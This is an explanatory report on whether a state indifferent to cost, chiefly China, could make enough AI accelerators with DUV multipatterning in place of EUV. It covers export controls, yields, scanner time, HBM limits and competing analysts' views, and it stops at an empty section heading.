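# Whether a state that ignores cost can make enough AI chips without EUV lithography

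## How chips are patterned without EUV, and what "viable" means

Leading chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest patterns on computer chips, including processors for artificial intelligence (AI). Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never had permission to ship one to China. Chinese chipmakers use an older machine, the immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanner, and compensate for its coarser resolution by patterning the same layer in several passes. This produces working chips, but it is slower, ruins more of them and costs more per wafer. A company in a competitive market could not work this way for long, but a state that treats AI chips as a strategic good might choose to. China is the obvious case, since its largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, already uses DUV machines to make the Ascend AI processors that Huawei designs. The dispute is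 mostly about whether such production can yield enough chips to provide computing power on the scale that leading AI developers use.

### How a scanner prints a layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and many levels of metal wiring above them. A chip factory, or fab, builds the stack on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. For each layer, the fab deposits a film, coats it with a light-sensitive resist and loads the wafer into a scanner. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes the scanner as essentially a projector. It shines light through a mask that carries the pattern, and its optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The wafer then moves slightly and the scanner prints the next copy. A developing bath removes the resist that the light struck, a plasma etches the film where the resist is gone, and the fab cleans the wafer and starts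 on the next layer. Each new pattern has to line up with the one beneath it. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment overlay, and TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025) links smaller overlay errors directly to higher yield, the share of chips that work.

The fineness of the pattern depends on the light and the lens. The relation is the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML writes as

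CD = k₁ · λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the scanner can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect, and k₁ is a coefficient for everything else in the process. Engineers lower k₁ with better masks, resists and illumination, but diffraction prevents them from pushing it below 0.25. A mask of closely spaced lines splits the light into separate beams, which spread further apart as the lines get finer. The lens must collect at least two of these beams to reproduce the lines on the wafer. If they spread too far apart for that, the resist receives uniform light and no lines are printed.

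Immersion DUV scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. A lens in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, but a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises that limit, and ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* gives 1.35 for the company's best DUV optics. EUV scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Most materials absorb this light, so the scanners have to use mirrors in a vacuum, and their numerical aperture is only 0.33, or 0.55 in the newest "High-NA" model. They can still print finer features than DUV scanners because their wavelength is much shorter.

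| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Floor on CD (k₁ = 0.25) | CD in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | about 38 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm |

The practical figures for EUV come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The figure for immersion is 38 nm, half the minimum pitch of 76 nm. Pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so it covers a line and a gap and equals twice the critical dimension. At 38 nm an immersion scanner already runs at a k₁ of about 0.27, which leaves almost no room to print smaller features with a single exposure at this wavelength.

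Node names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" are labels for manufacturing generations, not measurements of a chip's features. The tightest lines on a 7 nm-class chip repeat roughly every 30 to 40 nm. The tightest repeat distance that a single immersion exposure can print is therefore about twice what is needed, or slightly more, but a fab can close that gap by other means.

### Several passes for one layer

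These methods are called multipatterning. The simplest form divides a dense pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and then prints and etches the lines in between. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch, and they can add a third or fourth mask to print finer patterns. The weak point is overlay, which is how accurately the patterns line up. The second set of lines has to fall midway between the first, and an error of a few nanometres makes one gap too narrow and the next too wide.

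Self-aligned double patterning removes that risk, because no second mask places the extra lines. The fab prints sacrificial lines, called mandrels, and covers them with a thin, even film. It then etches the film off every horizontal surface, leaving it only on the side walls of the mandrels, and dissolves the mandrels. Each mandrel leaves two thin upright spacers, which, as Semiconductor Digest puts it, "pitch-split" the original pattern. The thickness of the film sets the width of the lines.

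In self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), a fab runs the spacer sequence twice to get four lines for each original one. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a process for making fins, the narrow blades of silicon at the core of a modern transistor. The researchers started with a single immersion exposure at a pitch of 90 nm and transferred the pattern to mandrels. They grew silicon dioxide spacers on the mandrel walls, trimmed them with a fluorine plasma and removed the mandrels with an oxygen plasma. After a wet clean, they deposited and trimmed a second set of spacers, removed the remaining core material with a chlorine plasma, and etched the resulting pattern into silicon at a pitch of 22.5 nm.

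The lithography blogger chentfred, in *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, puts the smallest pitch that self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) can reach with immersion scanners at 19 nm, a quarter of the 76 nm possible with a single exposure. A standard EUV scanner reaches 26 nm in one exposure. So wavelength alone does not stop a chipmaker without EUV from drawing lines as dense as its rivals'.

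A circuit needs more than parallel lines. Spacers form around a mandrel, so some of the finished lines are closed loops, and SemiWiki notes that further lithography steps are needed at the end to cut them apart. Each cut needs its own mask and another pass through the scanner, which adds a chance of misalignment. At 7 nm, Tom's Hardware counts up to 34 patterning steps with DUV against nine with EUV. Spacers also come in pairs, which gives designers less freedom in where they run wires. SMIC filed a patent application in October 2024 that combines SAQP with litho-etch-litho-etch to restore some of that freedom. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred expects the compromise to reduce transistor density.

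Two other methods avoid EUV. Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned template into the resist, and Canon of Japan sells a machine that does this. Electron-beam writing uses a beam of electrons to draw the pattern directly on the resist, one spot at a time, without a mask.

### Which machines China may buy

The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and it restricted immersion scanners in stages. Since 1 September 2023 ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i and later immersion models, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). In October 2023 the United States began to restrict two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, arguing that they contain American parts, according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024). The Dutch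 government took over that licensing on 7 September 2024. Officials decide licence applications case by case, so the requirement is not a flat ban, but it also covers spare parts and software updates for controlled machines already in China, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*. Less advanced DUV machines remain on sale. China took 33% of ASML's tools by number in 2025, for fabs that run older nodes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in December 2026, would restrict most of the DUV machines that are not yet controlled, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

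### From wafer to data centre

Analysts measure a fab's capacity in wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production each month. A wafer of advanced chips spends roughly three months in the fab before a saw cuts it into rectangles of circuitry called dies. The largest AI processors are so big that a wafer holds only about sixty, and one badly placed defect can ruin a die. Some designers therefore split a processor into smaller dies, or chiplets, and join them afterwards.

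A packaging plant mounts the working dies next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. China also struggles to obtain HBM. The finished package is an AI accelerator. Manufacturers put several accelerators in a server, and operators connect thousands of servers in a data centre with its own power and cooling. In most of the world, this supply chain crosses many borders. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Kwang and Lee) traces it from purified quartz to packaged chips and finds that different countries lead at different stages. A state under export controls has to carry out more of these stages at home.

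Losses multiply along the way. If W is the number of wafer starts, D the dies per wafer, Y the die yield, n the dies in each package and P the share of packages that work, then

accelerators = W × D × Y × P / n

In an illustrative case with round numbers, a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 dies per wafer and a die yield of 40%. If each accelerator package holds two dies and 90% of packages are good, the fab makes 108,000 accelerators a month. At a die yield of 80%, it would make 216,000.

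A new accelerator may be many times faster than an old one, so computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents rather than by counting chips. The H100 is an AI processor that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, with a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. An accelerator with 40% of that speed counts as 0.4 H100-equivalents, so the 108,000 accelerators in the example would amount to about 43,000 if each had that speed. The unit covers only peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory speed, the links between chips, software and electricity. It probably overstates the computing power of weak chips, because a large cluster of them tends to lose more time to communication than a smaller cluster of strong ones.

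### Three meanings of "viable"

The least demanding test of viability is whether working chips exist, and China has passed it. In late 2025 Huawei launched the Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3, its densest process without EUV. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by Kwang and Lee, rated its performance on par with that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone. SMIC also makes AI processors, including Huawei's Ascend 950. But a small production run with very low yields would also pass this test, so passing it is little evidence that a country can make enough AI chips.

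A harder test is whether the state can make enough chips for one frontier developer, meaning one company or state project with as much computing power as the leading AI developers use at the time. The threshold is an absolute number of H100-equivalents, and it must be set for a particular date because the leaders keep buying chips. A government can make the threshold easier to reach by directing most of the national supply to a single user and using chips from several years of production together.

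The most demanding test is whether national output rivals that of the United States. American companies design their AI chips at home but have most of them made in Taiwan, so the fair comparison is with the chips these companies can obtain, wherever they are made. National totals also cover far more than one developer's training runs, because they include the computing power that serves AI to customers and that businesses, universities and armed forces use. American supply is growing, so Chinese output would have to grow at least as fast to keep the ratio from falling. China could equip one frontier developer and still fall short of the American total by a factor of ten. That shortfall would affect its economy quite differently from how it would affect a single military or scientific project.

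### Where a producer stops

Cost limits how far a commercial chipmaker can push DUV. The cost of a working die is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of good dies on it, D × Y, so halving the yield doubles the cost. Hindustan Times reports an estimate from industry insiders that DUV production of advanced chips yields about 40%, against a usual 80%. At those yields, each working die would cost a DUV producer twice as much even if its wafers cost the same, and the additional exposures make them more expensive. Competitors with EUV set the market price, so the DUV producer cannot recover the difference. TrendForce's judgement that the cost and yield problems of DUV become "increasingly difficult to sustain" below 7 nm is about profitability, and only indirectly about physics.

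Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Kwang and Lee that Beijing can keep funding its chip industry without worrying about returns, and that this has made Chinese firms "partly immune" to sanctions. If the state covers the losses, a fab with a 40% yield can stay open and process twice as many wafers as it would need at 80%. The immunity is only partial because every spoiled die still uses up scanner time, chemicals and clean-room space. If a layer takes three exposures where EUV would take one, and half as many dies survive, each working die requires six times as many exposures on that layer. The state can pay for those exposures, but the fab still needs enough scanners to make them.

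A producer that ignores cost therefore stops only when it runs out of some physical input. Economists call the input that runs out first the binding constraint. If a country has enough scanners for 1 million accelerators a year, enough electricity for 2 million and enough HBM for 600,000, it will make 600,000. More scanners or a better yield would not raise output until the supply of memory grew. In general, dividing the available quantity of each input by the amount one accelerator requires gives the number of accelerators that input can support, and output equals the smallest of these numbers.

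Density can also reach a limit. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools. Geometrically, SAQP can produce finer lines than a 7 nm-class chip needs, so if Dai is right, the obstacle is more likely to be overlay errors and defects than resolution.

Money secures some of these inputs more reliably than others. A government can pay for fabs and power stations and expect to have them within a few years. If the manufacturer is not allowed to sell it a scanner, it can only fund attempts to build one at home, with no certain date of success. Even a state that ignores expense has to weigh other uses for the scanners it has. The same types of DUV machine make the 28 nm chips used in cars and consumer electronics, of which China produces about two-thirds of the world's supply, and any scanner that Beijing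 assigns to AI processors is unavailable to those industries.

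## Three answers and where they part

Huawei's executives admit that their AI chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and even their sharpest critics accept that China can make a significant number of them. They disagree about whether that is enough. Huawei and much of the Chinese chip industry argue that a large enough number of weaker chips can do the work of fewer strong ones. A paper from a Washington think tank argues that China does not have to match American output, because one well-equipped developer would be enough. Sceptics reply that China lacks inputs that money cannot buy quickly, and that Nvidia keeps improving its chips in the meantime.

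### Volume in place of quality

In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote at Huawei's annual conference, Xu (2025) said that mainland China would lag in process nodes for "a relatively long time". He reasoned that a lasting supply of computing power must therefore come from the nodes that Chinese fabs can use. Huawei connects more chips together to compensate for its lack of access to better transistors.

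This works only if someone tolerates losses. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that socialism takes on unprofitable tasks because one of its goals is to develop society (interview annotated in Schneider 2025, *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*). Ren was talking about railways and dams, but South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, describes Chinese chipmaking similarly. Many Chinese chipmakers earn little, he says in The Korea Herald's *China’s homegrown DUV jolts chip industry, but yield test looms*, but they keep advancing with massive state support.

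The process also has to work, and analysts outside China think it can. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judge ASML's older NXT:1980 immersion scanners fully capable of making 7 nm-class chips. They think the same machines could probably go further if throughput and yield "can be ignored or subsidized", a condition that a producer that ignores cost would meet. SemiAnalysis wants tighter export controls, so it has some reason to stress what the uncontrolled machines can do, but SMIC's N+3 chips also support its conclusion.

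The most distinctive part of Huawei's case is about the links between chips. Ren argues that clusters make up for the limits of single chips, as mathematics makes up for physics. Linking chips over longer distances is difficult because copper cables carry a lot of data but can join two cabinets at most, while optical cables reach further but fail more often. Xu said that Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable and extended their range beyond 200 metres. Huawei uses these links to build what it calls a SuperPoD, many cabinets of processors that software can treat as one computer.

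Xu announced a SuperPoD of 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips for late 2026, and a cluster of 64 such SuperPoDs with more than 520,000 chips. The cluster would perform 524 million trillion 8-bit operations a second. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion, so the cluster would equal roughly 265,000 H100s. Its successor, with over a million Ascend 960 chips, would equal about 1 million H100s. These are design maximums, and Huawei has to obtain enough chips to reach them.

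Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs by September 2026, according to *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Many of them are probably the older type, which holds up to 384 chips. Huawei also brought the first Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, to early 2027. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in one data centre in northern China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in ABC Color's *Huawei presenta una nueva gama de clústeres para IA* (2026). That would be about 81,000 H100-equivalents. ABC Color also gives 4,000 processors as the limit for Huawei's newest optical SuperPoD, well below the 15,488 that Xu had promised for the Ascend 960 generation. The two figures may describe different configurations, or Huawei may have found the larger machine hard to build.

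Volume also requires more fabs, and two articles in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES support the claim that China is building them. Yu (2026), in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, describes a "near-frenzied" expansion of Chinese production capacity. She attributes it to a national need for control over critical process nodes, a strategic motive rather than a commercial one. Her title expresses the hope behind the whole argument, that China might catch up in chips while still behind in the machines that print them. Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, reports that AI investment is speeding up the growth of advanced-node, memory and equipment production, and gives a projection of 66% self-sufficiency in advanced nodes by 2035. But a self-sufficiency rate compares output with China's own demand, so it could rise while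 China fell further behind the United States.

Huawei also plans to increase transistor density by stacking layers of transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, says the company will use it to make 1.4 nm chips by 2031, according to Mint's *Huawei plans 1.4nm chips by 2031 as China races to catch TSMC*. Here "1.4 nm" refers to the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip, not to finer printing. If LogicFolding works in volume, it would contradict the industry's consensus that chips at 5 nm and below need EUV.

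SemiAnalysis supports only the part of the argument about logic dies, which do the computing, though it is sometimes cited in favour of the whole. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would soon make enough of these dies to stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production. They expected high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to become the bottleneck instead, and held that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. As evidence they point to recent trade talks, in which Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools. This is suggestive at best, because the officials may have thought it hopeless to ask for the tools.

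Public statements need some discounting because speakers have reasons to understate or overstate Huawei's strength. Schneider points out that Beijing and Huawei gain from looking weak, because Washington may then see less need to enforce its controls. Nvidia, which wants permission to sell in China, gains from making Huawei look strong. In a single interview, Ren made Huawei look both weak and strong, saying that its chips were a generation behind but that stacking and clustering already produce results on a par with the best.

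### Enough for one developer

Barath Harithas makes a different argument in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He argues that export controls on chips are really about AI, and that analysts who compare national chip totals are measuring what is easy to count. He thinks the question is whether China can gather enough computing power in one place for at least one of its labs to match the leading American ones. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a state does not need as many warheads as its rival.

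The argument depends on a single cluster being much smaller than a national total. Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China about 4.6 million. The largest American training cluster he cites, which xAI built in Memphis, had about 100,000. He expected American clusters to grow to between 300,000 and 500,000 accelerators and later to 1 million. A cluster of 500,000 would take about 11% of his Chinese total, so a threefold national disadvantage would not prevent China from building one.

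China would still have to bring the chips together, and Harithas thinks the state is equipped to do it. In 2022 it launched a national network meant to pool computing power much as a grid pools electricity. In 2023 it created a Central Science and Technology Commission at the top of the Communist Party. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads both this commission and the group that approves mergers and directs research money in the semiconductor industry. Harithas adds that the chips may not have to be in the same building, since Chinese developers reportedly already train models across several data centres.

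He also says the strategy would stop working if training one leading model takes millions of accelerators by 2030, as some experts expect, because China could no longer assemble them from whatever it has available. The comparison with deterrence is weakest here, because a country with enough warheads to deter an attack can keep roughly that number, while a developer with enough chips for this year's leading model may need several times as many two years later.

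The paper is also hard to apply to production without EUV. Of the 4.6 million accelerators, 2.69 million were Nvidia products modified for the Chinese market and made by TSMC in Taiwan. Another 1.9 million were Huawei chips, but Patel and colleagues report that TSMC also made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, in breach of export controls. Harithas therefore shows that China could equip a leading developer from mixed sources, but not that it could do so with DUV scanners alone.

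He also counts chips without weighting them by speed. His total includes 1.9 million Nvidia chips of the H20 class, many of them projected deliveries. McGuire finds in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations) that Nvidia's H200 has more than six times the processing power of an H20. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so those 1.9 million chips would equal only about 300,000 H100s. One cluster could still be large by early-2025 standards, but it would take a much larger share of the national supply than the raw count suggests.

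### Inputs that money cannot buy quickly

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council, makes the sceptical case. He calculates a country's new computing power by multiplying the performance of each chip by the number of chips. In an interview published as ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he says that he and his colleagues in government always assumed China could link its chips without any loss. His argument would therefore hold even if SuperPoDs succeeded completely. He says a system of 15,000 chips gives Huawei little advantage if it can make only four such systems.

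McGuire thinks manufacturing equipment limits the number of chips China can make. He accepts that China is very good at learning to make foreign products, but he regards chips as the exception because the missing tools are among the most complicated machines ever built, and China could in principle master everything else and still lack an EUV scanner. He estimates that China would need most or all of the present capacity of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, to match Nvidia in 2027.

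Jordan Schneider, who conducted the interview, argues that AI chips differ from solar panels and electric cars, where outsiders also underestimated China, because Chinese firms overtook those industries while Western competitors were small or indifferent. In AI chips they face Nvidia and TSMC, which receive investment from all over the world and make more and better chips every year. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's chip output by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's computing power.

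Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reaches a similar conclusion through a more detailed analysis. It expects a shortage of HBM to limit Huawei's output first. As Chinese memory production grows, the main constraint starts to shift by 2028 from memory supply to the performance of each chip, although memory is still scarce that year. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, because Nvidia is also building larger packages and stacking its dies, with denser transistors. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, Epoch AI finds that it would still be far behind.

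Epoch AI gives Huawei less credit than McGuire does for linking chips. In Huawei's 384-chip system, all the chips can communicate at full speed at the same time. In the 8,192-chip version, messages between distant chips have to share links, so performance depends on software that keeps most of the traffic local. Huawei's software is immature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Still, Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems. Some current models are divided into many specialised parts that exchange very short messages, which suits Huawei's design.

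Two further DIGITIMES articles lean towards the sceptics. Hsiao (2026) grants in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese contract chipmakers filled their fabs and made money in the first half of 2026. They did so on older nodes, and China still lagged in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced processes. Kuo (2026) reports in *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check* that the German manufacturer Zeiss thinks advanced packaging can improve a chip but cannot fully replace EUV. Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's EUV scanners, so it has an interest in saying this. Huawei could accept the claim, since it plans to make up for part of the disadvantage by using more chips.

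### One output, two verdicts

Much of the disagreement between Huawei's supporters and the sceptics comes from their using different tests. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of what Epoch expects from Nvidia. That leaves China far short of rivalling the United States. But it would be a great deal for a single developer, enough to fill Xu's 520,000-chip cluster more than three times over or DeepSeek's planned data centre about ten times.

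McGuire and Epoch AI express nearly all their results as shares of Nvidia's output. Even when they allow for more chips or more smuggled memory, they find that China never comes close to Nvidia. But a share of Nvidia's output doesn't show whether one developer has enough chips. Huawei's figures describe a single cluster, which doesn't show how many clusters a country can fill. Xu boasted that his would have 1.3 times the computing power of xAI's Colossus, then the largest in the world. Huawei's leaders also differ on what the clusters should achieve. Ren speaks of meeting current needs, while Guo Ping, the chairman of its supervisory board, wants clusters to narrow the gap with the United States, according to ABC Color.

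McGuire partly concedes the narrower test. Asked which totals matter, he says China might put all its efforts into a single firm, which could "potentially" support one real competitor. He adds that the rest of the Chinese industry would be short of chips and that the problem would get worse with each generation of models. This is close to Harithas's position, including the warning about the long run.

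Separating the tests still leaves a factual disagreement. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 depends partly on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so this year's output may exceed what China can sustain alone. The threshold is also rising. According to McGuire, the computing power used for a leading training run has multiplied by 4.2 each year since 2018. If the number of chips rose at the same rate, a requirement of 300,000 H100-equivalents would exceed 5 million after two years. Developers can also train for longer, so the number of chips probably rises more slowly, but Chinese output would still have to grow fast to keep one developer at the frontier.

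### The points in dispute

The choice between these positions turns on the following questions of fact:

- How much scanner time does an AI chip need without EUV, and could nanoimprint or electron-beam machines take over some of the layers?
- How many large dies survive the process? McGuire's sample calculations assume fab yields of 10% to 30%. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's yields to improve as its 7 nm-class processes mature.
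- How many advanced wafers can China start each month, and how many will go to AI? McGuire notes that Huawei also needs over 50 million phone chips a year. Patel and colleagues reply that it could cut back, because other Chinese phone makers can still buy from TSMC.
- Can China keep its imported immersion scanners running, and when can it replace them? Shim Dae-yong, a former SK hynix vice president, told The Korea Herald that a Chinese immersion scanner could need at least two to three years to prove itself in mass production, with initial yields of perhaps 10% to 20%.
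- Can the state build fabs and power supplies at the same pace? Ren counts electricity among China's advantages.
- How soon can Chinese firms supply enough HBM and package it reliably? Global Times' *Global chip market is large enough for CXMT to expand* cites a Bank of Korea report that expects a large expansion at CXMT, China's leading memory maker, but actual output below its nominal capacity.
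- How much computing power do very large clusters of weak chips lose to communication and poor software?
- Have other states sustained uneconomic production of a strategic good for long enough, and did they face a competitor that was improving this quickly?
- How much can China add through imports, smuggling and rented computing power? McGuire estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more than its own fabs could supply in a year until 2028 or 2029.
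- How fast do the needs of a leading developer and the output of Nvidia grow, compared with what Chinese fabs can add?

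## What multipatterning costs in scanner time

Quadruple patterning takes many process steps per layer, but only four or five use the scanner. The rest use deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection machines. The scanner steps matter most for a producer that ignores cost, because China can probably build most of the other machines sooner. At a 2025 trade fair, the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier showed etching and deposition equipment but no lithography system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

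### Which steps use the scanner

*Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS* (Pflüger, Kline and colleagues, 2019) examines fine parallel lines whose pitch was reduced from 128 nm to 32 nm. SMIC appears to start from the same pitch when it makes the fins of its N+3 process. For such a layer, each step of SAQP uses the following machines.

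| Step | What the fab does | Main machines | Pitch afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print | Exposes the core lines and etches them into a film | Scanner, coating track, etcher | 128 nm |
| First spacer | Coats the cores evenly, then etches the coating off all horizontal surfaces | Deposition tool, etcher | 128 nm |
| Remove cores | Dissolves the cores and leaves the side walls standing | Etcher | 64 nm |
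| Second spacer | Repeats the coating, etching and removal on the new lines | Deposition tool, etcher | 32 nm |
| Cut | Exposes and etches openings wherever a line has to end | Scanner, coating track, etcher | 32 nm |

The scanner can easily print the first lines in a single immersion exposure, because their 128 nm pitch is far above the 76 nm limit. Later steps make the lines four times denser without returning the wafer to the scanner.

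The later steps copy the first pattern, including its errors. If the printed lines are 1 nm too wide, the gaps between them are 1 nm too narrow. In the finished pattern, some gaps are then 1 nm too wide and others 1 nm too narrow, so gaps that should be equal differ by 2 nm, an error engineers call pitch walk. When a fab etches fins through such a pattern, small differences in spacing can cause large differences in depth. The errors are also hard to measure. Pflüger and colleagues measured lines with deliberate pitch walk by scattering X-rays off them, with an uncertainty of 0.5 to 2 nm, about as large as the error in the example.

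An analyst on SemiWiki thinks spacer thickness and repeated etching are harder to control in SAQP than the first exposure is, and suspects they contribute to the low yield of N+3. If so, more scanners would not fix the problem.

Cutting the wires takes most of the scanner passes. When the breaks in the wires are too close together for one immersion exposure, the fab has to divide them among several cut masks. The openings are also hard to print, because a very short rectangle comes out as an ellipse or a circle and can leave a ragged end on the wire. Michael Lercel of ASML said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* that the theoretical number of exposures is enough only for plain parallel lines, and that any other pattern needs more.

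### What SMIC achieved on N+3

Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor for SemiAnalysis and examined slices of it under an electron microscope. They compared it with a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, a 7 nm-class process. N6 uses EUV on several layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*.

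The finest wires on N+3, in the lowest metal layer, M0, have a pitch of 32.5 nm, against about 40 nm on N6. SMIC's N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, about 5% more than N6's 107.7 million. The widths of N+3's M0 wires alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm, a sign of quadruple patterning.

Finer wires account for only part of the density. SMIC also placed electrical contacts directly on top of the transistor gates, which TSMC did not do in N6, and used only two fins per transistor. TSMC reached nearly the same density in N6 with double patterning on the M0, M2 and M3 layers.

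SMIC did not match the leading nodes in speed or efficiency. The fastest core on the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 W, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 W. Patterning accounts for only some of this gap, because Apple has better core designs and uses later TSMC nodes. Ahmad and Wagner also found only one library of standard circuit cells on the Huawei chip, whereas N6 offers a second with three fins per transistor for circuits that have to switch quickly. An AI processor on N+3 would probably be at a similar disadvantage, needing more electricity than one on a leading node for the same work.

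These measurements come from a few slices, and SemiAnalysis used the report to advertise its new laboratory and criticise its competitor TechInsights. But the two firms agree on how advanced N+3 is. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classes it as a more compact version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, still well short of the 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung.

### Exposures per wafer

SemiWiki's analyst used images of dismantled chips to estimate how many times SMIC exposes each of the lower metal layers. The table lists those estimates beside the pitches that Ahmad and Wagner report.

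| Metal layer | Pitch on N+3 | Pitch on N6 | Immersion exposures on N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | 4 to 5 |
| M1 | 38 nm | 57 nm | 4 |
| M2 | 40 nm | about 40 nm | 3 |
| M3 | 44 nm | about 40 nm | 3 |

The four layers take 14 or 15 exposures in N+3. N+2 takes 14 by the same method, so N+3's finer wires add at most one exposure across these layers. An EUV scanner could in principle print each layer in a single exposure.

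EUV reduces scanner time by less than it reduces the number of passes, because each EUV pass takes longer. Tom's Hardware gives 195 wafers an hour for ASML's NXE:3800E EUV scanner, or about 18 seconds per wafer, and 295 an hour for a recent immersion model, or about 12 seconds. Four EUV passes would take 74 seconds, while 14 or 15 immersion passes would take about three minutes, so immersion uses about two and a half times as much scanner time on these layers.

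Published counts for a complete wafer vary widely, mainly because they cover different layers. Tom's Hardware's article on Aishengna gives roughly 19 multipatterning masks for a 7 nm process without EUV, against about 10 for N7+, TSMC's first process with EUV. The count runs from the transistors up to M2. The article credits it to "one published comparison of SMIC's process" without naming the author or publication, so its counting rules are unknown. As a rough check, SemiWiki estimates 11 exposures for M0 to M2 on N+2, which leaves only eight of the 19 for the fins, the gates and the contacts to the transistors. This is plausible only if the 19 omit vias, the vertical connections between metal layers. The higher count of up to 34 DUV patterning steps probably covers more of the chip.

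The total number of masks is much higher. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult*, Kelvin Low of Samsung expected about 80 to 85 masks at 7 nm without EUV, compared with 60 at 14 nm. But many of these masks don't need an immersion scanner. For example, the top two metal layers of the Kirin 9030 have pitches of 1,920 and 4,600 nm, which much older machines can print. *ASML debunks peak litho narrative* also gives about 80 to 85 layers for N7+, even though that process uses EUV, so we can't infer much about the immersion workload from these totals.

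For N+3, 34 immersion exposures per wafer is probably too low. The lines on M0 to M3 take 14 or 15, and SemiWiki's analyst notes that the vias can need a similar number of masks. That makes nearly 30 without counting fins, gates or contacts. An upper estimate of 60 leaves another 30 for those features and for the metal layers that need only one immersion exposure each.

Replacing EUV with multipatterning takes more scanner time at 5 nm than at 7 nm. Samsung and TSMC use EUV on 12 to 14 layers at 5 nm, compared with 5 to 7 at 7 nm, according to *SPIE 2020* (Jones, 2020). SemiWiki's analyst describes a 2019 experiment in which TSMC patterned the M0 metal layer for a 5 nm-class process with five immersion exposures and no EUV. If every EUV layer needed five exposures, the 12 to 14 layers would require 60 to 70, and the layers that already used double patterning with immersion would add more.

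A Shanghai research group published a complete scheme for 5 nm without EUV in 2023. In *CSTIC 2023*, Chen writes that the scheme uses up to six masks on some layers and estimates about 80 masks for the multipatterned layers alone. Adding up to 20 single exposures for coarser layers gives a range of 80 to 100. Better methods might reduce the total. Chen, who also blogs as chentfred, finds that SMIC's recent patent application needs at most five masks per layer, even at a 24 nm pitch.

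### Wafers per scanner

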